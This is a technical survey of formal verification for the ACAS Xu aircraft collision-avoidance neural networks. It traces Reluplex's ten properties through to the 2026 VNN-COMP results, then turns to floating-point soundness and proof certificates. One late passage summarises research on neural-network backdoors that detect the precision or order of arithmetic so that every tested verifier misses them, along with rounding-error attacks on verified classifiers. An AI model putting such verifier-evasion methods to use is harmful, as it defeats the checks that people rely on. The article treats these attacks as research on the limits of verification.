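| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower than the ownship | ρ ≥ 55,947.691; v_own ≥ 1,145; v_int ≤ 60 | COC score is at most 1,500 | All 45 |
| 2 | Same as property 1 | Same as property 1 | COC score is not the highest | The 36 whose previous advisory is a turn |
| 3 | Intruder directly ahead and flying towards the ownship | 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800; −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06; ψ ≥ 3.10; v_own ≥ 980; v_int ≥ 960 | COC score is not the lowest | 42 (all except N₁,₇, N₁,₈ and N₁,₉) |
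| 4 | Intruder directly ahead and flying away, but slower than the ownship | 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800; −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06; ψ = 0; v_own ≥ 1,000; 700 ≤ v_int ≤ 800 | COC score is not the lowest | Same 42 as property 3 |
| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left | 250 ≤ ρ ≤ 400; 0.2 ≤ θ ≤ 0.4; −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.005; 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 400; 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 400 | Strong right has the lowest score | N₁,₁ |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away | 12,000 ≤ ρ ≤ 62,000; 0.7 ≤ θ ≤ π or −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.7; −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.005; 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 1,200; 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 1,200 | COC has the lowest score | N₁,₁ |
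| 7 | Large vertical separation | 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760; −π ≤ θ ≤ π; −π ≤ ψ ≤ π; 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 1,200; 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 1,200 | Neither strong left nor strong right has the lowest score | N₁,₉ |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760; −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π; −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1; 600 ≤ v_own ≤ 1,200; 600 ≤ v_int ≤ 1,200 | Weak left or COC has the lowest score | N₂,₉ |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory weak right | 2,000 ≤ ρ ≤ 7,000; −0.4 ≤ θ ≤ −0.14; −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.01; 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 150; 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 150 | Strong left has the lowest score | N₃,₃ |
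| 10 | Intruder far away | 36,000 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760; 0.7 ≤ θ ≤ π; −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.01; 900 ≤ v_own ≤ 1,200; 600 ≤ v_int ≤ 1,200 | COC has the lowest score | N₄,₅ |

The original limits use 3.141592 where the table has π. Property 6's upper limit of 62,000 ft exceeds the 60,760 ft that properties 7, 8 and 10 use as the maximum range.

Later papers often misstate properties 1 and 2 as requiring the network to advise COC. Property 1 requires COC's score to stay below a fixed threshold, so a network could satisfy it and still advise a strong turn if that turn scored lower. Property 2 just forbids ranking COC last of the five advisories. Only properties 6 and 10 require the network to advise COC.

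In some of the regions, there is also no advice that could help. In property 3, the two aircraft are at most 1,800 ft apart and close at 1,940 ft/s or more, so they meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves the ownship about 20 ft sideways, far too little to keep the aircraft 500 ft apart. In property 5, the intruder is already within 400 ft and tau is zero, so vertical separation is lost. By the usual definition, every state in that region is an NMAC. Proofs of these properties can show that a network gives sensible advice, but not that the advice comes early enough to keep the aircraft apart.

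### What Reluplex found

Each running time below is the total for all the networks on which the property had the same result. The totals exclude cases that timed out, for which Katz and colleagues give no times.

| Property | Result | Running time | Case splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proven on 41 networks | 109 h 35 min | 1,522,384 |
| 1 | Timed out on 4 | – | – |
| 2 | Proven on 1 | 8 min | 88,388 |
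| 2 | Violated on 35 | 22 h 54 min | 284,515 |
| 3 | Proven on 42 | 7 h 49 min | 52,080 |
| 4 | Proven on 42 | 3 h 28 min | 23,940 |
| 5 | Proven | 5 h 23 min | 58,914 |
| 6 | Proven | 50 h 5 min | 548,496 |
| 7 | Timed out | – | – |
| 8 | Violated | 11 h 8 min | 116,697 |
| 9 | Proven | 27 h 41 min | 227,002 |
| 10 | Proven | 5 h 32 min | 88,520 |

The tests covered 171 cases, each pairing one property with one network. Reluplex proved the property in 130 cases, found violations in 36 and timed out on 5. The 166 cases it settled took about ten days of computing in total. A timeout doesn't show whether the property holds, and researchers later retried those five cases with faster tools.

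Reluplex avoids checking every combination of active and inactive ReLUs. Property 1 needed about 37,000 splits per network, whereas 300 ReLUs allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits. The deepest chain of nested splits had 69 splits, for property 8.

Larger regions generally took longer to check. Properties 3 and 4 cover small regions and took about 11 and 5 minutes per network. Property 6 covers a region about 20,000 times larger than property 3 and took more than two days on one network. Property 7 covers the entire input range and timed out. Size was not the only factor, since properties 5 and 9 cover regions about as small as property 3's but took 5 and 28 hours. Both require one particular advisory to beat the other four, which gives the solver more to rule out, though that alone would not explain such a large difference.

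Property 2 failed on 35 of the 36 networks. Katz and colleagues later decided that this was acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. That explains why COC might not rank first after a turn advisory, but not why it would rank last.

### The first counterexample to property 8

Property 8 describes an encounter that should be harmless. The intruder is behind the ownship and to its right, both aircraft are flying fast in nearly the same direction, and they will not lose vertical separation for another 100 seconds. The previous advisory was weak left, and the network should either repeat it or end the alert.

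After 11 hours and 8 minutes, Reluplex found an input for which N₂,₉ does neither. Katz and colleagues reported that the network's output for this input also disagreed with the lookup table, so the error was in the network and not just in the property. They planned to correct it by retraining the network.

Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, so the search confirmed a known fault. This is reassuring about the solver, because an independent method had found the same problem, but it is weak evidence that proof tools find faults that simulation misses. The solver's advantage lies more in the 130 cases it proved, which no number of simulated encounters could have established.

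### Small changes to the input

Katz and colleagues also tested whether small changes to the input can change the advisory. They call a network δ-locally-robust at a point if changing each input by up to δ never changes which advisory scores best. They chose five arbitrary points on one network and tried five values of δ at each, from 0.01 to 0.1.

At three of the points, Reluplex proved that the advisory stays the same for every δ up to 0.1. At the other two, it proved this for 0.025 but found a counterexample at 0.05. Each of the 25 tests took between one second and just over four hours.

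δ presumably refers to the networks' rescaled inputs. If so, the limits in CAISAR's tutorial imply that a δ of 0.025 is about 1,500 ft of range, 9 degrees in each angle and 30 ft/s or slightly less in each speed. These disturbances are large enough that the proofs cover a useful margin of sensor error around those five points.

The two failures are harder to interpret, because any system that gives different advice in different situations has boundaries where the advice changes. A point close enough to a boundary will fail the test even if the boundary is in the right place. Katz and colleagues therefore say that acceptable values of δ have to be set for each point separately.

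They also defined a global version, which compares two copies of the network on slightly different inputs anywhere in the input range and limits how far their scores may differ. This version doubles the number of ReLUs and requires searching the whole input range instead of a small region, and they could prove it only for small networks.

### How much the properties cover

The figures below give the share of a network's inputs that each property covers. They are calculated from the limits in the table and do not come from the paper. They take the ranges in property 7 as the complete set of inputs.

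For property 3, the region covers 300 of 60,760 ft in range (0.49 per cent), 0.12 of 6.28 radians in θ (1.9 per cent), 0.042 of 6.28 radians in ψ (0.66 per cent) and a fifth of each speed range. Multiplying these five shares gives about one part in 40 million of the input space.

| Property | Share of one network's inputs |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 40 million |
| 4 | Zero, because ψ has a single value |
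| 5 | 1 in 180 million |
| 6 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 7 | All |
| 8 | 1 in 920 |
| 9 | 1 in 32 million |
| 10 | 1 in 29,000 |

Across all 45 networks, the cases Reluplex proved cover about one part in 5,000 of the inputs. Nearly all of that comes from property 1, which does not determine the advisory. Without properties 1 and 2, the share falls to about one part in 85,000.

These shares weight all combinations of inputs equally, although some matter more than others. Most of the input range covers distant intruders that pose no immediate threat, and a small region can contain many of the dangerous encounters. A low share therefore means that the ten properties constrain almost none of the networks' behaviour, not that the networks are unsafe.

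Some of the gaps involve head-on intruders, whose ψ can be just below π or just above −π because the two values describe nearly the same heading. Property 3 includes only values just below π, so it leaves out an intruder whose heading is a degree or two to the other side of exactly opposite. Properties 5, 6, 9 and 10 include only values just above −π, and only within about half a degree of exactly opposite headings.

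The properties leave a much larger gap for crossing traffic. Apart from property 7, every property that applies to an intruder closer than 55,947 ft requires the two aircraft to be flying in nearly the same or nearly opposite directions. If an intruder is a mile away and crossing the ownship's path at a right angle, only property 7 applies. That property covers just one network, the one for a previous advisory of COC and a tau of 100 seconds, and is one of the cases on which Reluplex timed out.

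## Verifier running times from Reluplex to GPU branch and bound

Reluplex took an average of 2 hours and 40 minutes per network to prove property 1 on 41 of the prototype networks and timed out on the other four. In 2026, the verifier PyRAT proved the same property on all 45 networks in between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds each, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

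### Intervals that keep track of their inputs

*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, by Wang, Pei and colleagues, introduced ReluVal in 2018, a year after Reluplex. ReluVal's central idea is to replace the equation solver with arithmetic on ranges of numbers. The paper's example network has two inputs, x between 4 and 6 and y between 1 and 5, and two hidden neurons, which compute 2x + 3y and x + y. The output is the first neuron minus the second, and the property to verify is that the output never exceeds 20.

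With plain ranges, the first neuron lies between 11 and 27 and the second between 5 and 11. This gives an upper bound of 27 − 5 = 22 on the output, which doesn't prove the property. The output can't actually reach 22, because the first neuron is 27 only when both inputs are at their highest, and the second is 5 only when both are at their lowest.

ReluVal keeps the formulas as well as the ranges. It subtracts one formula from the other to get x + 2y, then substitutes the input ranges. The output lies between 6 and 16, which proves the property.

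This works because both neurons are always active. When a ReLU could be either active or inactive, no single linear formula describes its output, so ReluVal has to replace some or all of the formula with fixed numbers, which again discards information about how the output depends on the inputs. It then cuts the input region in half and starts over on each half. In the example, even plain ranges succeed after one cut. The output is at most 16 for y from 1 to 3 and at most 20 for y from 3 to 5.

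To decide which input to split, ReluVal estimates how strongly each input can affect the output and multiplies that by the width of the input's range. It then halves the range of the input with the largest product. If the output can only rise, or only fall, as an input grows, ReluVal needs to check only the two ends of that input's range. It also runs the network on the midpoint of each box to see whether it is a counterexample.

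### Splitting five inputs or 300 neurons

Reluplex splits on neurons and ReluVal splits on inputs. To see why that can matter, take a network with one input x between 0 and 8 and seven hidden neurons:

$$h_k = \max(0,\; x - k), \qquad k = 1, \dots, 7$$

Any of the seven could be active or inactive somewhere in the range, which makes 2⁷ = 128 combinations on paper. Halving the input fixes several neurons at once:

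| Range of x | Always active | Always inactive | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | None | None | 1 to 7 |
| 0 to 4 | None | 4 to 7 | 1 to 3 |
| 4 to 8 | 1 to 4 | None | 5 to 7 |
| 0 to 2 | None | 2 to 7 | 1 |

Seven cuts produce eight ranges of width 1. Within each range, every neuron is either always active or always inactive, so the network's output is a straight line. The other 120 combinations of neuron states cannot occur. For example, neuron 5 is never active while neuron 2 is inactive. A solver that splits on neurons can detect impossible combinations, as Reluplex does by tightening bounds, but it has to repeat that work after each split. Halving the input range never creates an impossible case.

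The same limit applies to the prototype networks. Each of the 50 neurons in the first hidden layer switches along a flat boundary in the five-dimensional input space. By a standard result in geometry, 50 such boundaries divide the space into at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{5} \binom{50}{i} = 2{,}369{,}936$$

pieces, whereas 50 independent switches would have about 10¹⁵ settings. Later layers add more pieces, but all of them still have to fit into five dimensions.

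Input splitting suits ACAS Xu because it takes few numbers to describe an encounter, but the advantage disappears when a network has many inputs. Halving each of five inputs once turns one box into 32, while doing the same to the 784 pixels of a small image would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. Wang and colleagues also tried ReluVal on a digit-recognition network with 784 inputs. It proved 956 of 1,000 images safe when each pixel could change by 1 and 721 when each could change by 2, and the share fell quickly for larger changes.

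### What "200 times faster" means

Wang and colleagues report that ReluVal was 200 times faster than Reluplex on average. Their times for the ten original properties are totals over the networks tested:

| Property | Networks | Reluplex | ReluVal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | Over 123 h | 4 h 3 min | Over 30 |
| 2 | 34 | 34 h 17 min | 32 h 34 min | 1 |
| 3 | 42 | 9 h 44 min | 5 h 17 min | 2 |
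| 4 | 42 | 3 h 52 min | 7 min | 32 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 h 27 min | 4 min | 107 |
| 6 | 1 | 61 h 12 min | 47 s | 4,729 |
| 7 | 1 | Over 24 h | 2 h 34 min | Over 9 |
| 8 | 1 | 12 h | 40 s | 1,069 |
| 9 | 1 | 32 h 21 min | 4 h 21 min | 7 |
| 10 | 1 | 6 h 35 min | 11 s | 2,165 |

They added five properties, with ratios from 36 to 24,580. It is hard to derive the figure of 200 from these 15 ratios. Their median is 107, and their arithmetic mean is over 2,300 because of one extreme property, which took Reluplex 43 minutes and ReluVal a tenth of a second. The total times are at least 420 hours for Reluplex and 49 for ReluVal, a ratio of about 8.5.

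Wang and colleagues set Reluplex different time limits for different properties, so the ratios marked "over" depend partly on those limits. The figure for property 8 also looks like a time limit, since it is within a hundredth of a second of twelve hours. The best-known claim about ReluVal, that it took 4 hours where Reluplex had not finished after more than 5 days, matches the row for property 1, which gives the total time for 45 networks.

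The number of processors also differed. Wang and colleagues ran ReluVal, which checks its boxes in parallel, on 16 processor cores (8, according to their abstract), and they describe solvers like Reluplex as hard to run in parallel. If the table gives elapsed times, ReluVal probably used more total processor time than Reluplex on property 2. On properties 6, 8 and 10, ReluVal was thousands of times faster, and 16 cores explain very little of that difference.

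Wang and colleagues also tested each part of ReluVal separately, a cleaner comparison because nothing else changes. Keeping formulas instead of plain ranges cut the running time by 99.99 per cent. Halving the range of the most influential input, rather than taking the inputs in turn, cut it by up to 96 per cent, and the shortcut for inputs that push the output in only one direction cut it by about 17 per cent.

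### Marabou, star sets and path enumeration

Marabou, from the same group as Reluplex, replaced it in 2019. Like Reluplex, it searches for an input that satisfies a list of equations and ReLU pairs, but it also analyzes the network as a whole to tighten bounds, much as ReluVal does. It can also divide the input region into parts and search them in parallel, so it combines input splitting with neuron repair.

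Another line of work follows the entire set of inputs through the network, layer by layer. In 2019, Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, described each set as a star, which consists of a centre c, some direction vectors v and a list of linear limits on how far to go in each direction:

$$x = c + \sum_i \alpha_i v_i, \qquad C\alpha \le d$$

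A layer's weighted sums change c and the vectors but not the limits, so this step takes little computation. An earlier method that stored the same sets as ordinary polyhedra needed much more computation here, and the star version was over 70 times faster.

At a ReLU, the exact method splits the star in two where the neuron's input crosses zero. Suppose the star is a square, with both coordinates between −1 and 1, and the first coordinate goes through a ReLU. The right half stays the same, and the left half collapses onto a vertical line segment because every negative first coordinate becomes zero. Both results are stars, and each records the inputs it came from. When a property fails, the method can therefore return every input that violates it, whereas Reluplex stops after finding one.

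In the worst case the number of stars doubles at each neuron. Tran and colleagues also give an approximate method that never cuts. If a neuron's input x lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, its output y must lie inside a triangle:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge x, \qquad y \le \frac{u\,(x - l)}{u - l}$$

This helps with the network from the first section that computes y = |x|. With x between −1 and 1, plain ranges gave an upper limit of 2, and lowering it to 1 required a split at zero. The triangle limits the two hidden neurons to at most (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which add up to 1 for every x, so it gives the limit of 1 without a split.

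On the ACAS Xu networks, the exact method was on average 19 times faster than Reluplex when run on several cores, and the approximate method was 118 times faster without running in parallel. The approximate method is sound but incomplete, whereas Reluplex is complete, so their running times are not directly comparable. The approximate method still proved many of the ACAS Xu properties that two similar approximate methods could not, because those methods bounded the ReLU more loosely than the triangle relaxation does.

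The tool nnenum, from Stony Brook University, uses stars to enumerate paths, which are the combinations of active and inactive neurons that inputs in the region can produce. It follows a star through the network and splits it at neurons that could be either active or inactive. Before splitting, it tries faster approximations, and if one of them settles the remaining part of the network, it skips all the paths inside that part. The tool is therefore complete but doesn't have to enumerate every path.

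### Linear bounds on a graphics processor

alpha-beta-CROWN, which came first overall in the 2025 and 2026 competitions, encloses each undecided ReLU between two straight lines and carries these lines through the network. What comes out is a pair of linear formulas in the inputs, one always above the true output and one always below. Finding the highest or lowest value of such a formula over a box is trivial, and no equation solver is needed.

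The upper line is the top edge of the triangle. The lower line can be y = αx for any slope α from 0 to 1, and the best slope depends on the property being checked. Suppose an output is max(0, x) − x/2, with x between −1 and 1, and the property is that it is never negative. The lower formula is −x/2 with α = 0 and x/2 with α = 1, and both fall to −0.5. With α = 1/2, the terms cancel and the bound is zero. The verifier searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, repeatedly adjusting them to improve the final bound.

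The beta in the name refers to a second set of adjustable numbers. When the verifier splits on a neuron, it creates two cases, one where the neuron's input is positive and one where it is negative. The beta values add each case's sign constraint to the bound calculation, which would otherwise omit it.

The verifier uses ordinary branch and bound. It computes bounds for a box, discards the box if the bounds prove the property, and otherwise splits it. Computing the bounds is mostly matrix multiplication, so a graphics processor (GPU) can handle a large batch of boxes at once. The verifier can split on inputs or on neurons.

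### How ten properties became 186 instances

Katz and colleagues originally tested 171 pairs of a property and a network. In their later work on Marabou, they checked properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks. The annual competition, VNN-COMP, adopted this version, which also includes properties 5 to 10 on one network each, for a total of 4 × 45 + 6 = 186 pairs. The 15 additional pairs apply properties 2, 3 and 4 to networks that the original tests left out.

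VNN-COMP also put its problems in standard formats that different verifiers can read. Since 2021, every network has come as an ONNX file, a common format for exchanging neural networks, and every property as a VNN-LIB file, a text format that lists the limits on the inputs and outputs. As with Reluplex, the file describes a violation of the property, so the answer "unsat" means that no input violates the property and it holds.

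The organisers allow at most six hours per benchmark, which gives each of the 186 instances 116 seconds. Teams choose between rented machines of equal cost, including one with 64 virtual processors and no GPU and one with 32 virtual processors and an Nvidia A10G GPU. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and an unanswered instance scores zero. From 2025 the competition gave no bonus for speed (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), so a team gains no points by cutting a running time from 20 seconds to 2.

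The table below compares the tools on the full set and on property 1, the only property that covers all 45 networks and holds on every one. The times for 2017 and 2018 are averages, and the 2026 entries give the shortest and longest times.

| Year | Tool | Hardware | Settled | Time per network, property 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Reluplex | – | 166 of 171 | 2 h 40 min (41 networks) |
| 2018 | ReluVal | 16 cores | 169 of 169 | 5 min 25 s |
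| 2026 | alpha-beta-CROWN | 32 virtual processors, GPU | 186 of 186 | About 2 s |
| 2026 | PyRAT | 32 virtual processors, GPU | 186 of 186 | 1.1 to 2.8 s |
| 2026 | Vibecheck | 32 virtual processors, GPU | 186 of 186 | 3.3 to 5.4 s |
| 2026 | NeuralSAT | 32 virtual processors, GPU | 183 of 186 | 11 to 31 s |
| 2026 | nnenum | 64 virtual processors | 183 of 186 | 1 to 78 s |
| 2026 | SuperSimple | 64 virtual processors | 92 of 186 | None proven |

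Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code, matched tools that other groups had developed over several years. The benchmark no longer separates the best verifiers. The 2026 competition also included two new sets of 50 instances based on the ACAS Xu networks, called isomorphic and monotonic. On the isomorphic set, alpha-beta-CROWN solved all 50 instances, PyRAT 40 and Vibecheck 38. All three found a counterexample in every instance of the monotonic set.

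### The questions that stayed hard

ReluVal improved least on Reluplex for property 2, where it averaged 57 minutes per network, only slightly less than Reluplex. Most of the answers were counterexamples, which are quick to check but were hard to find. ReluVal searches by halving boxes and testing their midpoints, which can take a very long time to reach a small region of violations.

Later tools usually look for a counterexample before attempting a proof, starting from some input and following the slope of the scores towards a violation. SuperSimple, an intentionally basic verifier that Ladner and colleagues included as a baseline, found 38 of the benchmark's 47 known violations this way. But success depends on where the search starts. A similar attack by Wang and colleagues on 40 cases with known violations found 24 of them with 50 starting points and only 6 with 10.

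Some instances of property 2 were still difficult for weaker tools in 2026. Alpha-beta-CROWN found the counterexample for N₁,₅ in half a second and PyRAT found it in 6 seconds, but ACT needed 76 seconds and NeuralSAT did not find it. On networks where the property holds, such as N₁,₇, N₁,₈ and N₁,₉, ACT took 35 to 86 seconds to prove it.

Property 9 was also hard to verify. It covers a tiny part of one network's input range, yet ReluVal took more than four hours to check it, longer than for property 7, which covers the entire input range of another network.

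Property 7 had defeated Reluplex altogether. ReluVal settled it in 2 hours and 34 minutes, but Wang and colleagues' table of times doesn't include the answers. The competition results imply that the property is false. Ladner and colleagues count 47 violations in the 186 instances, and the other properties can account for at most 46:

- Property 2 fails on five of the nine networks whose previous advisory is COC.
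- Property 2 fails on at most 34 of the other 36. Reluplex reported 35, but Wang and colleagues found that rounding errors had produced false counterexamples.
- Properties 3 and 4 can fail only on the three networks each that Reluplex did not test, which makes at most six.
- Property 8 fails on its one network.
- Property 1 holds on all 45 networks, and Reluplex proved properties 5, 6, 9 and 10.

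The remaining violation must be of property 7. In at least one encounter, the aircraft are 100 seconds from losing vertical separation and the previous advisory was COC, yet N₁,₉ advises a strong turn. The three leading tools all found such an encounter within the 116-second limit.

### Algorithms, hardware and tuning

On property 1, PyRAT's time in 2026 was about 6,000 times shorter than Reluplex's in 2017. But the competition subtracts startup time, which for PyRAT is 7.5 seconds, several times longer than the proof itself. With startup included, a single query would take about 9 seconds, and the ratio would be closer to 1,000. Both ratios understate the gain, because Reluplex's average leaves out the four networks on which it timed out.

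Nobody has run all these tools on one machine, so we can't say exactly how much of the speedup comes from hardware. A GPU does not seem to be essential. nnenum solved 183 instances without one, including property 1 on every network in 78 seconds or less, and PyRAT came third overall in the 2025 competition on the machine without a GPU. Many processors help more, but even if they accounted for a factor of 100, a factor of 10 or more would still have to come from the algorithms.

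SuperSimple uses the same kind of optimised linear bounds as alpha-beta-CROWN but does no splitting, and it failed to prove property 1 on any of the 45 networks. Better bounds reduce the number of splits a verifier needs, but this result suggests that on these networks they aren't enough without splitting.

Tuning is the hardest part to measure. Teams may choose different settings for each benchmark, and the ACAS Xu instances have been public and unchanged for years, so developers can try out settings on the exact instances they will be tested on. NeuralSAT's developers say they use no tuning, and their tool still solved 183 of the 186 instances within two minutes each. On property 1, it took at least 11 seconds per network, while PyRAT usually took less than 2. Some of that difference may be due to tuning, but the two tools also work differently.

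## How far results on this benchmark can be trusted and generalised

By 2026, three verifiers could settle all 186 ACAS Xu instances within two minutes each. Anyone relying on these answers needs to know whether they are correct and whether they hold for the network as it runs on a real computer. Researchers choosing a verifier for another network also need to know whether one that does well on ACAS Xu is likely to do well on theirs.

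### Real numbers and floating point

Most verifiers treat a network as a function on the real numbers. A computer runs it in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of binary digits and rounds after every step. An invented network with one hidden neuron shows how far apart the two can be:

$$h = \max(0,\; x + 2^{24}), \qquad y = h - 2^{24}$$

With real numbers, y equals x whenever x is positive, so y is at least 0.5 for every x from 0.6 to 1. In single precision, the next number after 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) is 2²⁴ + 2, so adding 1 or less to 2²⁴ rounds back to 2²⁴. This makes y equal to 0 for every x in the region, and the running network violates the property throughout it even though the proof is correct for real numbers.

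The result also depends on the order of the additions. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which equals 0 in double precision, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 equals 1. Hardware that computes in parallel can change the order from one run to the next.

Trained networks rarely contain offsets of 16 million, and their rounding errors are usually tiny. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that tiny errors can be enough to make a verified network fail. They attacked image classifiers that MIPVerify, a complete verifier, had declared robust, meaning that no small change to the pixels could change the label. They darkened an image until slightly more darkening would have changed MIPVerify's result. At that point, some image within the allowed pixel changes had almost equal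 scores for two labels. They used the verifier to find that image, then shifted its pixels at random by up to 0.0000002 until the real software gave the wrong label.

They tried this on 64 images with five ways of computing the same network, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. The results depended heavily on the software. They succeeded in 32 of the 64 cases that used Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, and in 8 of the 64 that used ordinary matrix multiplication on the same graphics processor.

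Another attack, by Zombori and colleagues (2021), exploited numerical errors in the verifier's underlying solver, according to Szász and colleagues. Szász and colleagues built networks with a backdoor that detects the precision or order of the arithmetic and changes the network's behaviour in response. Every verifier they tested missed it, including those that handle their own rounding errors correctly. Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not have helped, because the backdoor is absent when the network is computed in real numbers.

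Neither study used the ACAS Xu networks, and nobody suspects those networks of hiding a backdoor. Rounding can still affect them where two advisories have almost equal scores. The threshold of 1,500 in property 1 becomes about 3.99 on the networks' own scale, so an error of one millionth on that scale equals about 0.0004 on the original one. If such an error gives an aircraft the second-best advisory, that advisory is almost as good as the best one at that moment. Rounding threatens the proof more than the advice, because a user who sees only "holds" can't tell how close the scores came to violating the property.

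Jia and Rinard warn that the obvious remedy, proving a slightly stronger property such as that the right advisory has the best score by some margin, guarantees nothing if the verifier's own errors have no known limit. They would prefer a verifier that rounds every bound outwards and accounts for the exact software that will run the network. Such verification is hard for large networks on graphics processors, but a prototype network needs only 13,000 multiplications, and an avionics computer could do them in a fixed order. Szász and colleagues prove, for sums, that interval arithmetic bounds the floating-point result if the order that produces the extreme values is known. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known limit.

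### Certificates for a proof

Running the network can confirm a counterexample, but it can't show that none exists. For that, the user has to trust the verifier, and verifiers have bugs. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, modified Marabou to produce a proof that no counterexample exists, which a much simpler program can check.

Their example has two inputs, x₁ between 2 and 3 and x₂ between −1 and 1:

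$$b_1 = x_1 - x_2, \quad f_1 = \max(0, b_1), \quad b_2 = -2 f_1, \quad f_2 = \max(0, b_2), \quad y = f_2$$

The question is whether y can lie between 0.25 and 0.5. The certificate is a tree that follows the solver's case splits, with a contradiction at the end of each branch:

| Case | Contradiction |
|---|---|
| First ReLU inactive, so b₁ is at most 0 | b₁ = x₁ − x₂ is at least 2 − 1 = 1 |
| First active, second inactive, so y is 0 | y has to be at least 0.25 |
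| Both active, so b₂ is at least 0 | b₂ = −2x₁ + 2x₂ is at most −4 + 2 = −2 |

The equation for b₂ in the last row is not one of the network's own. The solver derived it from three others, and the certificate stores only the multipliers:

$$-2\,(x_1 - x_2 - b_1) + 1\,(-b_2 - 2f_1) - 2\,(b_1 - f_1) = -2x_1 + 2x_2 - b_2 = 0$$

The checker multiplies, adds and substitutes the limits on x₁ and x₂, without any search. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear equations and limits has no solution. If the checker uses exact arithmetic, rounding errors in the solver cannot make it accept a false proof, because wrong multipliers fail the check.

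Isac and colleagues tested the method on the ACAS Xu networks. Marabou produced certificates in almost all cases, and producing them added 5.7 per cent to its running time on average. Checking a certificate was usually much faster than solving the original problem.

The checker is also a program, so the next step was to verify it. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) began this work, and *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) continued it, with versions of Farkas' lemma formalised in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover.

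Certificate size is the main practical obstacle. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that a certificate grows with the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons. Reluplex needed about 37,000 splits per network for property 1. A proof tree with that many splits, and a multiplier for each of the network's 305 equations at every leaf, would hold about 11 million numbers, although many would be zero. Each bound that the solver tightens along the way also needs its own small proof, as *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes.

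VNN-COMP does not yet require certificates, which Ladner and colleagues call a longer-term goal. Accepting the two-second proofs of 2026 therefore still means trusting the tools. Even with certificates, the floating-point gap would remain, because certificates concern the real-number equations.

### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

The 2026 competition shows how often verifiers go wrong in practice. The regular track had 3,373 instances from 24 benchmarks, including ACAS Xu. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect:

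| Tool | Incorrect, whole regular track | Incorrect, ACAS Xu only | Where most of them occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 46 | Sentence classifiers (661) |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 0 | Sentence classifiers (86) |
| nnenum | 58 | 1 | Sentence classifiers (54) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 0 | Encoded logic puzzles (14) |
| ACT | 10 | 3 | Distorted digits (7) |
| SobolBox | 2 | 0 | Image generators (2) |
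| CORA | 1 | 0 | Encoded logic puzzles (1) |
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 1 | 0 | Hidden counterexamples (1) |

These counts include both false proofs and a much less dangerous fault, counterexamples that were missing or failed the organisers' check. Agate's developer attributes the tool's poor result partly to a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples. On ACAS Xu, nnenum's only error was on property 2 for N₁,₅, the instance whose counterexample had already proved hard to find.

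The organisers also changed how they check counterexamples. Earlier competitions allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that broke the specification's limits by a small tolerance, which enlarged the region the specification defines. Property 4, for example, fixes the intruder's relative heading at exactly zero, and any tolerance turns that value into a range. One tool could then correctly prove the property while another received credit for a counterexample just outside the specified region.

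Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to lie exactly within the stated limits. The organisers run it through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime and compare the outputs with the property. If the outputs miss the violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that reported the counterexample still gets full points, but the organisers don't use it to penalise a tool that claimed a proof. For ACAS Xu, 0.0001 corresponds to about 0.04 in the unscaled advisory scores. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a counterexample very close to the limit may still pass in one software environment and fail in another.

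False proofs are harder to detect because they are usually discovered only when another tool finds a counterexample. On a benchmark of 200 questions about vision transformers, a kind of image classifier, ACT claimed to prove all 200, whereas alpha-beta-CROWN proved 123 and no other tool proved more than 111. Nobody has shown any of ACT's answers to be wrong, but the benchmark's creators had removed most instances with known counterexamples and warn that it may not expose unsound tools.

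The scoring also rewards good guesses. A wrong answer loses only 15 times as many points as a correct one earns, so answering raises a tool's expected score whenever the answer is more than 94 per cent likely to be correct. SobolBox searches for violations by sampling and optimisation, and may report that a property holds when it finds none. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". It gave 115 of them on ACAS Xu, and none was penalised.

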